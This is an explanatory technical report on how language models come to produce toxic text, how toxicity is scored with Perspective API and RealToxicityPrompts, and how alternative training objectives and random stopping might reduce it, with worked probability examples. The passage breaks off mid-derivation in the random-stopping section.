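# Training objectives and random stopping as ways to reduce toxic text from language models

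## How language models come to produce toxic text, and how it is scored

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. Language models write chatbot replies and autocomplete suggestions, but they can also write insults, slurs and threats, sometimes after an inoffensive prompt. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, called this behaviour "neural toxic degeneration" and published about 100,000 prompts for measuring it. Two possible remedies are training the model on a different objective and stopping generation at a random point.

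### From web text to probabilities

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for" as an illustration. Their example model gives the next word "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program picks one of these at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the opening and runs the model again on the longer text. If the pick is "all", the new probabilities put 0.77 on "the". The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the steps, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general, for a text of $n$ tokens:

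$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

These probabilities come from training. Developers gather a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and run the model over it. At each position they adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) so that the token that really came next gets more probability. The quantity they drive down is the average negative logarithm of that probability:

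$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $N$ for the number of tokens in the training text. Lowering $L$ means raising the likelihood of the training text under the model, hence the name likelihood objective. A token that had a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that had a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula does not depend on what a token means, so a slur in the training text adds as much to the sum as a preposition that had the same probability.

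Suppose the words "she's full of" occur 1,000 times in the training text, and an obscenity follows 200 of those times. The average loss over those 1,000 places is lowest when the model gives the obscenity a probability of 0.2. A model that avoided the word would have a higher loss because it would predict what people wrote less accurately.

One of the prompts that Gehman and colleagues used was "So, I'm starting to think she's full". OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 continued it once with "of water" and some rambling about swimming, and another time by completing an obscene idiom. A toxicity classifier scored the first continuation 0.019 and the second 0.925 on a scale from 0 to 1.

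A model can learn to produce toxic text even if only a small share of its training text is toxic. Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training collection were toxic, although OpenAI had used a blocklist to keep out offensive Reddit communities. To test whether the training text was the cause, they trained GPT-2 further on roughly 150,000 highly toxic documents. The chance of at least one toxic text among 25 generated without a prompt rose from 0.33 to 0.93.

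Perplexity, $\exp(L)$, expresses the training loss $L$ on a more readable scale. It is usually computed on text that the model did not train on, and lower is better. GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 18 on held-out text from its own collection, so its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 18 equally likely tokens. Researchers use perplexity as a stand-in for fluency in two ways that are easy to confuse. Gehman and colleagues checked how well their altered models still predicted real text, while other researchers compute the perplexity of text that a model has written.

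Lower perplexity does not always mean better generated text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that searching for the most probable continuation tends to produce bland phrases repeated endlessly. They argued that good generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human writing, which is much less predictable than the text such a search produces.

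### Drawing text from the probabilities

Because the most probable text is dull, programs usually sample each token from the model's probabilities. They usually adjust those probabilities before each draw, and there are three common ways to do so.

Temperature divides the model's raw scores by a number $t$ before they become probabilities. If $u_l$ is the raw score of token $l$, then

$$p(l)=\frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{j}\exp(u_j/t)}$$

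A value of $t$ below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen $p$, so the group grows when the model is uncertain and shrinks when it is not. Applied to the textbook's four words, the three methods give:

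| Setting | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus with p = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |

These settings can raise or lower toxicity. Cutting off the tail removes a slur that was an improbable next word, but it also spreads the removed probability over the remaining words, so an obscenity that was already among the most likely next words becomes slightly more likely. A fair comparison between two models therefore requires the same sampling settings for both.

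A program that generates text also needs a rule for when to stop. The vocabulary of a model such as GPT-2 includes an end-of-text token, which marks where a training document ends. The likelihood objective treats it like any other token, so the model gives it a high probability where human documents tended to end. The program stops when it draws this token. Most experiments also set a fixed maximum length. Holtzman and colleagues capped their passages at 200 tokens, and Gehman and colleagues capped theirs at 20.

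### What counts as toxic

The usual definition of toxic text comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that runs a free scoring service called Perspective API. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a comment as toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it will probably drive somebody out of the conversation. This covers much more than hate speech, including both threats and swearing at a stranger, and it depends on how readers react, not on a list of words. Perspective also gives separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity, but research on language models mostly uses the overall toxicity score. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call the service the de facto standard for measuring toxicity, having found 241 papers that use or study it.

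The toxicity score is based on human ratings. In the procedure that *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) describes, three to ten paid raters read each comment and mark whether they find it toxic. The label is the share who do, so a comment that six of ten raters call toxic gets 0.6. Jigsaw then trains a classifier to predict these labels from the text alone. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that Jigsaw trained on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. Given a new text, the classifier returns a number between 0 and 1.

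That number estimates how likely readers are to find the text toxic, not how bad the text is, so a mildly rude comment that everyone recognises as rude can score higher than a veiled threat that half the raters miss. Researchers commonly use 0.5 as the threshold for calling text toxic. Gehman and colleagues read the score as a probability, but Hartmann and colleagues argue that it is not calibrated to any real-world quantity. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) showed that scores from different years do not compare well because Jigsaw retrains the classifier. The service will run only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

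### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

To build their test, Gehman and colleagues took English sentences from an open-source replica of GPT-2's training data, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored every sentence with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the 0-to-1 scale. They then split each sentence in half and used the first half, 11.7 tokens long on average, as the prompt. After filtering, the set held 21,744 toxic prompts, with scores of 0.5 or more, and 77,272 non-toxic ones.

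Toxic sentences are rare on the web, but this sampling method deliberately makes them half the sample. About 50,000 of the complete sentences scored 0.5 or more, but fewer than 22,000 of the first halves did, so more than 27,000 of the "non-toxic" prompts, over a third, are the openings of sentences that scored as toxic when complete. These openings contain nothing offensive, but a model that predicts web text well may assign a higher probability to toxic text after them. Toxicity rates on the non-toxic prompts as a whole are therefore probably higher than the rates after ordinary harmless openings.

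For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at $p=0.9$, and Perspective scores each one. Two summary figures follow. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual benchmark that uses the same measure, gives a formula that amounts to

$$\mathrm{EMT}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\max_{1\le i\le K}t(c_{p,i})$$

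where $\mathcal P$ is the set of prompts, $K$ the number of continuations per prompt, $c_{p,i}$ the $i$-th continuation of prompt $p$, and $t$ the toxicity score. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. With two prompts, five continuations each and invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Highest | Any at 0.5 or more |
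|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.62 | yes |
| Prompt B | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.31 | no |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.31) / 2, or 0.465. Toxicity probability is one prompt out of two, or 0.5. Only one of the ten continuations is toxic, and the average of all ten scores is 0.173. Both metrics describe the worst text in a batch, which makes sense for a developer worried about a single bad reply, but they are easy to mistake for the toxicity of a typical text.

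These figures also depend on how many continuations the models write and how long they are. An extra continuation can raise the highest score but never lower it, and a longer one has more room for an offensive word. Figures from 25 short continuations are therefore not comparable with those from *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, where the models wrote 10 continuations of up to 512 tokens at temperature 0.7.

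In the original test, the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on non-toxic ones. Its toxicity probabilities were 0.88 and 0.48. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, scored nearly the same, with expected maximum toxicities of 0.75 and 0.52 and toxicity probabilities of 0.87 and 0.50. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on another large language model, used a related procedure and similarly reports that even after prompts of low toxicity, at least one continuation was very likely to count as toxic.

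These numbers are out of date, since both GPT models are long obsolete and Jigsaw has changed the classifier, but many experiments still measure their gains against them. The toxicity probability of 0.48 also sounds worse than it is, because it is the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 continuations. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, it would correspond to about 2.6% per continuation, since $1-(1-0.026)^{25}\approx 0.48$. Because the risk differs from prompt to prompt, 2.6% is a lower bound on the average.

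### Two places to intervene

An alternative objective replaces, reweights or adds to the likelihood loss, so training produces different parameters and therefore different probabilities. In the example of "she's full of", training with the likelihood objective gives the obscenity a probability of 0.2. A different objective might give it 0.02 and shift the remaining 0.18 to other words. Unlikelihood training adds a loss term that lowers the probability of chosen unwanted tokens. In conditional training, developers mark the training text as good or bad and supply the "good" marker when the model writes. Reward-based methods score whole generated texts and make the high-scoring ones more probable, usually with a KL penalty for moving the model's probabilities away from those of the original. All of these methods can also alter inoffensive text, so experiments usually report perplexity alongside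 toxicity.

Random stopping changes only how much text the program draws, leaving the model's parameters and next-token probabilities the same. For instance, the program might toss a weighted coin after each token and end the text on heads, regardless of what the text says. With a 10% chance of heads, texts would average ten tokens at most. The obscenity after "she's full of" would still have a probability of 0.2, but fewer texts would reach that point. The method needs no classifier or retraining, but it produces text that breaks off in the middle of a sentence. Content-dependent stopping instead uses a classifier or some other estimate to halt text that seems likely to become toxic.

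There is much more evidence on alternative training objectives than on random stopping. Researchers have tested the objectives many times, both by training models from scratch and by fine-tuning existing ones, and some have examined the trained models' internals to find out what changed. No published experiment appears to test random stopping as a remedy for toxicity, so the case for it rests on mathematical analysis and on studies of text length and related stopping rules. Mathematical analysis can also show which words gain probability when a given objective lowers the probability of a toxic word. Nearly all of the experiments rely on automatic toxicity scores, so comparisons of those scores with human judgement help show how much of the measured improvement is real.

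## What each training objective does to the probability of a toxic word

Suppose a model has only three possible next words: a toxic word with a probability of 0.2, and two neutral words, A and B, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. Alternative objectives move probability from the toxic word to A and B, but they differ in how much they move and how they divide it between the two. All figures for this example were calculated for this report from the published formulas and are not experimental results.

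Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the logits, the model's raw scores. The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the rate at which the loss grows as the logit rises, and each training step subtracts a multiple of this gradient from the logit. With the ordinary likelihood loss, the gradient for the toxic word's logit is 0.2 when the real next word is A or B, so the step lowers the logit a little. When the real next word is the toxic one, the gradient is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the step raises the logit. If the toxic word follows 20% of the time, these changes cancel on average (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8) and its probability stays at 0.2. To lower that probability, an alternative objective has to change this balance.

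### Penalties on toxic tokens

Unlikelihood training began as a cure for repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, let a likelihood-trained model always choose its most probable next token and found that about 43% of the four-token sequences in its output were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They added a term to the loss:

$$L=-\log p(x_t)-\alpha\sum_{c\in C}\log\bigl(1-p(c)\bigr)$$

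$x_t$ is the real next token, $C$ is a set of unwanted tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. To reduce repetition, $C$ holds the tokens that have already occurred in the text, so a program can fill it without judging meaning. A second version penalised repeated sequences in text that the model had written. Fine-tuning with it cut repeats to 13% and left perplexity almost unchanged.

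No such mechanical rule identifies toxic tokens, so developers need a word list or a classifier to choose them. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used a classifier to score each sentence of the training text. They kept the likelihood loss for sentences that scored well and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of the others.

Let $p$ be the probability of the toxic word and $z$ its logit. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, and the derivative of the penalty $-\log(1-p)$ with respect to $p$ is $1/(1-p)$. Their product, $p$, is the gradient of the penalty with respect to $z$, which is 0.2 in the example. The likelihood loss already has the same gradient with respect to $z$ whenever the real next word is a neutral one, so adding unlikelihood with $\alpha=1$ doubles the gradient.

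Reversed likelihood keeps the usual loss and flips its sign, so that the model gets a lower loss for predicting the toxic word badly. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, applied it to toxicity:

$$L=-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_j)+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_j)$$

The set $T$ contains the positions of the tokens judged most responsible for toxic output, at most 2% of the training text, and $\lambda$ is 1. The gradient of $+\log p$ with respect to the toxic word's logit is $1-p$, or 0.8 in the example, which is four times the gradient from unlikelihood.

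The gap between the two penalties widens as the toxic word becomes rarer. The last column of the table shows a third penalty, negative preference optimisation (NPO), with its strength setting $\beta$ at 1.

| Probability of the toxic word | Unlikelihood | Reversed likelihood | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.01 |

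Under unlikelihood training, the gradient on a toxic word's logit shrinks towards zero as the word's probability $p$ falls. Training therefore stabilises, but the remaining probability takes a long time to disappear. Under reversed likelihood, the size of the gradient grows towards 1 as $p$ falls, so training keeps lowering the logit. The loss also has no lower bound, because $\log p$ falls towards minus infinity as $p$ approaches zero.

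Both penalties raise the logit of each neutral word in proportion to its current probability, so A gains more of the freed probability than B. The next table shows five training steps that use only the penalty and update the logits directly, with a step size of 1.

| | Toxic word | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Unlikelihood, 1 step | 0.155 | 0.538 | 0.307 |
| Unlikelihood, 5 steps | 0.081 | 0.615 | 0.304 |
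| Reversed likelihood, 1 step | 0.068 | 0.625 | 0.307 |
| Reversed likelihood, 5 steps | 0.0001 | 0.948 | 0.052 |

After five steps of reversed likelihood, the toxic word's probability is nearly zero, but B, a harmless word, has also lost most of its probability. Real training mixes in likelihood steps on other text, which raise B's probability again, and without them the damage accumulates. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), a paper on making models forget chosen training texts, reports that reversed likelihood on its own soon turned a model's output into gibberish. It attributes the collapse to steps that can each change the output by a constant amount, so the model's distance from its starting point can grow linearly with the number of steps.

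The NPO loss that the paper proposes instead compares $p$ with the original model's probability $p_0$ and amounts to

$$L=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss initially pushes down the probability of a toxic word as strongly as reversed likelihood does, but the loss cannot fall below zero. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes more stable training to this lower bound. Coalson and colleagues used a loss without a lower bound, but they penalised few tokens and kept the ordinary loss on the rest. Their models remained usable, though with higher perplexity.

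### The cost to ordinary words

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) criticized unlikelihood in their research on mathematical reasoning. In *Negative Self-Distillation*, they trained models to move away from the answers of a copy instructed to reason badly. They argued that plain unlikelihood also penalizes ordinary grammatical tokens, which occur in both good and bad reasoning, and becomes unstable when a token's probability is near 1.

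Both objections carry over to toxicity if the penalty covers every token of a toxic sentence. In "Get lost as soon as you can, idiot", for example, a model may give the second "as" a probability of 0.99. The unlikelihood gradient is larger for more probable tokens, so on this harmless word it is 0.99, almost five times the gradient on a toxic word with a probability of 0.2.

Clean sentences undo some of this harm, because they also contain "as soon as" and the likelihood loss raises the probability of the final "as" again. Suppose that "as" always follows "as soon", and that a share $q$ of these phrases is in toxic sentences. With $\alpha=1$, the combined loss is lowest when "as" has a probability of $1-q$. If 4% of the phrases are in toxic sentences, the probability settles at 0.96 instead of 1, which is a tolerable error. If half of them are, it settles at 0.5, and the model gives the other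 half of the probability to ungrammatical continuations. The harm to ordinary words is therefore worst in contexts where toxic text is common.

The loss $-\log(1-p)$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, but its gradient on the logit is proportional to $p$ and so never exceeds a fixed maximum. This follows from Pei and colleagues' own derivation, although they describe the gradients as exploding. The remaining objection is that the largest gradients fall on the tokens the model is most certain of, which are mostly punctuation and function words.

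The remedy penalises a token only if the badly instructed copy gives it more probability than a normally instructed copy does, which exempts most commas and prepositions. It also replaces the penalty with $1/(2-p)$, whose gradient on the logit is $p(1-p)/(2-p)^2$. This gradient is about 0.05 for a word with a probability of 0.2 and 0.01 for one at 0.99, so the less probable word now gets the stronger push. The method improved scores on mathematics tests, but those results don't show whether it reduces insults.

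When Coalson and colleagues estimated which training data most encouraged toxic output, the top documents were full of commas and words like "the". To filter out tokens common to both toxic and non-toxic text, they subtracted each token's estimated effect on non-toxic output.

### Filtering, reweighting and conditional training

Developers can also keep the likelihood loss and filter toxic text out of the training data. If the filter removes every example with the toxic word and nothing else, 80 of every 100 examples remain, 50 with A and 30 with B. The loss is then lowest when the toxic word has probability 0, A has 0.625 and B has 0.375, so A and B keep their ratio of 5 to 3.

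Real filters miss some toxic text. If a filter misses one toxic example in ten, the toxic word ends up with a probability of 0.024. Korbak and colleagues discarded whole documents based on the average toxicity score of their sentences, so an isolated insult can easily remain in the training data. For example, a document with one sentence scored 0.9 and 49 scored 0.01 has an average of about 0.03.

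Reward-weighted regression keeps all the text but makes the bad parts count for less. It multiplies the log-probability of each sentence $x$ by a weight that depends on the sentence's reward $R$:

$$L=-\sum_{x}\exp\bigl(R(x)/\beta\bigr)\log p(x)$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how sharply the weights differ. In the work of Korbak and colleagues, $R$ is minus the classifier's toxicity score, so it runs from −1 for text that is certainly toxic to 0 for text that is certainly clean. Applied to the example, with a reward of −1 for the toxic word and 0 for A and B, the loss is lowest at these probabilities:

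| Objective | Toxic word | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reward weighting, β = 1 | 0.084 | 0.572 | 0.343 |
| Reward weighting, β = 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.605 | 0.363 |
| Reward weighting, β = 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Perfect filter | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Filtering is the extreme case, where toxic text has zero weight. A weight above zero never removes the toxic word completely, because the model still learns to predict it from the downweighted examples. Advantage-weighted regression, a variant, subtracts an estimate of the expected reward before computing the weight. If the estimate depends only on the preceding words, subtracting it multiplies the weights of all three words by the same factor, so the target in the example stays the same.

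Conditional training neither deletes nor downweights anything. The "good" or "bad" marker $c$ in front of each sentence simply becomes part of the text that the model learns to predict:

$$L=-\log p(c_1,x_1,c_2,x_2,\dots,c_n,x_n)$$

With perfect labels, the toxic word has a frequency of 0 after the "good" marker and the other two words have frequencies of 0.625 and 0.375, the same as with a perfect filter. After the "bad" marker, the toxic word has a frequency of 1 and the others 0. Weighting these by how often each marker occurs gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the toxic word, which is its frequency in the original text, so the model has lost no information about that text.

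Korbak and colleagues preferred this to filtering because the model can still learn facts and grammar from the toxic documents. But the toxic behaviour remains in the model, and anyone who can supply the "bad" marker can trigger it.

### Rewards with a KL penalty

The objectives so far adjust a loss on existing text. Reinforcement learning instead maximises the average reward $r$ of texts that the model writes itself. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if this reward is the only objective, the optimal model always produces the single best-scoring text. If a classifier gave one harmless reply a toxicity score of 0.01 and another 0.02, that trivial difference would be enough to move all the probability to the first reply.

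A KL penalty prevents the collapse. The objective becomes

$$J(p)=\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

where $p_0$ is the original model and the second sum is the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two models drift apart. The probabilities that maximise $J$ are

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\exp\bigl(r(x)/\beta\bigr)$$

with $Z$ a constant that makes them add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, takes a few lines. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(x)=\beta\log\bigl(Z\,p^*(x)/p_0(x)\bigr)$. Putting this into $J$ turns the objective into $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $p$ and $p^*$. The first part is fixed, and the second is smallest when $p$ equals $p^*$.

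With a reward of −1 for the toxic word, 0 for the others and $\beta=0.5$, the toxic word's weight is $0.2\times e^{-2}\approx 0.027$. The three weights add up to 0.827, and dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.033, 0.605 and 0.363. Reward weighting has the same target because the word frequencies in the training text equal the original model's probabilities here.

This objective is highest when the toxic word keeps a small probability, because reducing that probability to zero would raise the KL penalty more than the reward. $J$ is −0.200 at the original probabilities, −0.112 with the toxic word removed completely, and −0.095 at the optimum.

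The formula also implies that toxicity will persist where the toxic word was already very likely. A reward of −1 at $\beta=0.5$ multiplies the odds of the toxic word by 0.135 in every context. This lowers a probability of 0.2 to 0.033, but it lowers a probability of 0.9, after a hostile opening, only to 0.55. A smaller $\beta$ or a more negative reward lowers both figures further, and a ban lowers them to zero. Korbak, Perez and Buckley describe the ban as multiplying $p_0(x)$ by 0 for texts that contain a curse word and by 1 for all others. The acceptable texts then keep their relative probabilities, as they do with a perfect filter.

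### Learning from pairs of texts

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO needs pairs of texts in which a rater preferred one, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$.

The derivation starts from a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the chance that a rater prefers $y_w$ at $\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The optimum $p^*$ allows the reward to be written as $\beta\log(p^*(x)/p_0(x))+\beta\log Z$. The difference between two rewards no longer contains $Z$, which is very hard to compute because it is a sum over all possible texts. What remains is a loss that depends only on the two models' probabilities:

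$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right)$$

In the example, a reward gap of 1 means that raters prefer a neutral word to the toxic one in 73% of comparisons, since $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$. If they also split evenly between A and B, the DPO loss with $\beta=0.5$ is lowest when the toxic word has probability 0.033 and A and B have 0.605 and 0.363, as before. If raters reject the toxic word in 95% of comparisons, the gap is 2.9 and the toxic word's probability falls to about 0.0007. If they reject it every time, the optimal probability is zero, and the loss keeps shrinking as the log-probability falls without limit. The KL penalty therefore limits the fall only if raters disagree to some extent.

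Each DPO training step raises the log-probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected text. DPO thus partly reverses the likelihood objective, but it weights each pair less as the model learns to rank it correctly. When A is preferred to the toxic word, for example, the gradient on the toxic logit starts at 0.25 and then shrinks. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

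The loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two texts in a pair. If every pair sets A against the toxic word, B's logit never moves, but B can still lose probability because A's logit rises. Raising A's logit by 1 and lowering the toxic word's by 1 gives probabilities of 0.042 for the toxic word, 0.784 for A and 0.173 for B. The toxic word becomes less likely, as intended, but B also loses over 40% of its probability, even though no rater saw it.

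### Toxic sentences made of harmless words

The probability calculation is easy for a single toxic word, but much hostile language contains no such word. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019), an early attempt to train a chatbot not to give malicious replies, used targets such as "no one will help you". A penalty on a list of toxic tokens doesn't affect this sentence, since all five words are ordinary. Adding them to the list would damage the model's harmless sentences.

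In principle, a token penalty can depend on all the preceding text, so it could penalise the final "you" only after "no one will help", but someone must still choose that word. Coalson and colleagues note that toxicity is rarely confined to one token, and they also penalised the tokens directly before and after each selected token. This covers a two-word insult but not a threat that develops over a paragraph.

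Sequence-level rewards avoid the choice by scoring the finished text. The KL-penalised optimum then also lowers the probability of harmless words that tend to lead to toxic sentences. Adding up the formula for $p^*$ over all possible continuations gives the probability of a next word $w$:

$$p^*(w)\propto p_0(w)\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\exp(r/\beta)\mid w\bigr]$$

The expectation is an average over the texts that the original model would write after $w$. Suppose that 40% of the texts that continue with A are toxic and none of those that continue with B are. At $\beta=0.5$, A's weight is multiplied by 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.135 = 0.654. The new probabilities are 0.041 for the toxic word, 0.500 for A and 0.459 for B. A's probability has fallen relative to B's, although A itself is inoffensive.

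Training has to find that ideal result from individual scores. If each word of "no one will help you" has a probability of 0.3, the sentence has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. Training could make the sentence ten times rarer by making one word ten times less likely or each of the five words about 1.6 times less likely. The score does not distinguish between these options. Deciding which tokens are responsible for the score is called the credit assignment problem.

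The simplest method blames all of them equally. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, used a loss of this kind:

$$L=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(R_j-\bar R)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\bigl(x^{(j)}_t\bigr)$$

The model generates $m$ texts of $T$ tokens each, $R_j$ is the reward for text $j$, and $\bar R$ is the average reward of the batch. If one text in five is toxic and scores −1 while the others score 0, the average is −0.2. Every token of a toxic text then has a weight of −0.8, and every token of a clean text has a weight of +0.2. Over many texts, a comma that is equally common in both has an average weight of 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. In a small batch, however, the toxic texts may happen to contain more commas, and training then makes commas slightly less likely. Developers reduce this noise from sequence-level rewards by generating and scoring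 more text.

Lagutin and colleagues chose this approach partly because unwanted tokens are hard to specify for a property like toxicity, but they tested it only on repetition. In those tests, a single reward for the whole text, with the average reward subtracted, worked better than separate rewards for each token, so rewarding tokens separately does not guarantee better training.

DPO also compares whole texts, but well-chosen pairs can focus the update on the toxic words. If two replies begin with the same words, the probabilities of those words cancel in the loss, and only the tokens from where the replies diverge affect the update. If the replies differ only in their last word, the update applies almost entirely to that word, whereas with two unrelated replies it is spread over every token of both.

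None of these methods can detect an insult that the scorer misses. Coalson and colleagues note that Detoxify, a widely used classifier, was trained mostly on explicit toxicity. A model trained on its scores therefore gets no signal to avoid politely worded insults.

### From one context to a whole network

A network uses the same parameters to compute the probabilities after "she's full of", after "he's full of" and in a medical textbook, so a training step that makes an obscenity less likely in one place also changes its probability elsewhere. The calculations above leave this out by treating the three probabilities as if training could change each one separately, and the formulas do not determine how far the change spreads. After training on insults in English, a model might have learned to avoid particular words, hostility towards the reader or a whole subject on which people tend to be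 rude. All three could give the same loss on the training text but very different behaviour on new prompts.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley warn that a given network may be unable to represent the ideal target, $p^*$, and they distinguish this failure from choosing the wrong target. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO-trained models behave on inputs unlike their training data.

Objectives with similar targets can still produce different results. With perfect labels, conditional training and filtering have the same target probabilities, and how close reward weighting comes to them depends on its $\beta$. When Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models with each of the three, conditional training gave the best trade-off between low toxicity and general ability, while reward weighting reduced toxicity only slightly.

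## What random stopping can achieve in theory

Random stopping only shortens texts, so its benefit depends on how the risk of toxicity builds up as a text gets longer. A simple probability model shows roughly how large the benefit can be. The figures in the hazard examples were calculated for this report, not measured.

### A constant chance of turning toxic

Let the hazard $h$ be the probability that the next token makes the text toxic, given that it is not toxic yet. This analysis assumes that a toxic text stays toxic whatever follows. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same assumption about harmful output in general. The assumption is reasonable for a slur or a threat, which later polite text doesn't undo. It fits less well when toxicity is measured by a classifier's score for the whole text, because a long harmless continuation may bring the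 score back below 0.5.

In the simplest case the hazard is the same at every token. A text of $N$ tokens stays clean with probability $(1-h)^N$, so the chance that it turns toxic is

$$P=1-(1-h)^N$$

A hazard of about 0.001 per token is a reasonable starting point, because the smallest GPT-2's results on non-toxic prompts correspond to a risk of at least 2.6% per 20-token continuation, or about 0.0013 per token. At $h=0.001$, 18.1% of 200-token texts turn toxic.

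Now suppose that the program tosses a weighted coin before each token and ends the text with probability $s$. With probability $1-s$ it writes another token, which turns the text toxic with probability $h$. If the token is harmless, the program is back where it started, so the overall chance $P$ satisfies $P=(1-s)\,[h+(1-h)P]$. Solving for $P$ gives

$$P=\frac{(1-s)h}{s+(1-s)h}$$

For $s=0.01$, the formula gives a risk of 9.0% with no limit on length. A limit of 200 tokens multiplies this by $1-[(1-s)(1-h)]^{200}$, or 0.89, which lowers the risk to 8.0%. A 1% chance of stopping at each token therefore cuts the share of toxic texts from 18.1% to 8.0%.

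### Almost all of the gain comes from shortness

The coin also makes the texts much shorter. The program reaches token $k$ with probability $0.99^k$, and adding these probabilities for the first 200 tokens gives a mean permitted length of about 86. A developer could get texts of that length by setting a limit of 86 tokens, and 8.2% of them would turn toxic. The length limit therefore removes 9.9 of the 10.1 percentage points that the coin removes.

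The remaining 0.2 points come from the variation in length. Risk grows more slowly as a text gets longer, because some of the later toxic tokens appear in texts that are already toxic. A text of 86 tokens has a risk of 8.2%, and a text of 172 tokens has a risk of 15.8%, which is less than double. Because risk is a concave function of length, a mixture of short and long texts contains fewer toxic ones than the same number of texts of average length.

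This is a weak argument for randomness. The rule that takes most advantage of concavity is to choose at random, before the first word, whether to write all 200 tokens (43% of cases) or nothing. It has the same mean length of 86 tokens and a risk of 7.8%, slightly lower than the coin's, but it lowers the risk by concentrating the toxic tokens in fewer texts. The effect is larger where toxicity is common. At a hazard of 0.01, the risk is 48.9% with the coin and 57.9% with the fixed limit, but neither would be acceptable.

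If the hazard is constant, no stopping rule that ignores the content can reduce toxicity per token produced. To see why, let $N$ be the permitted length, drawn from any distribution, and let $M$ be the number of tokens written up to and including the one that turns the text toxic, or up to the end if none does. Then

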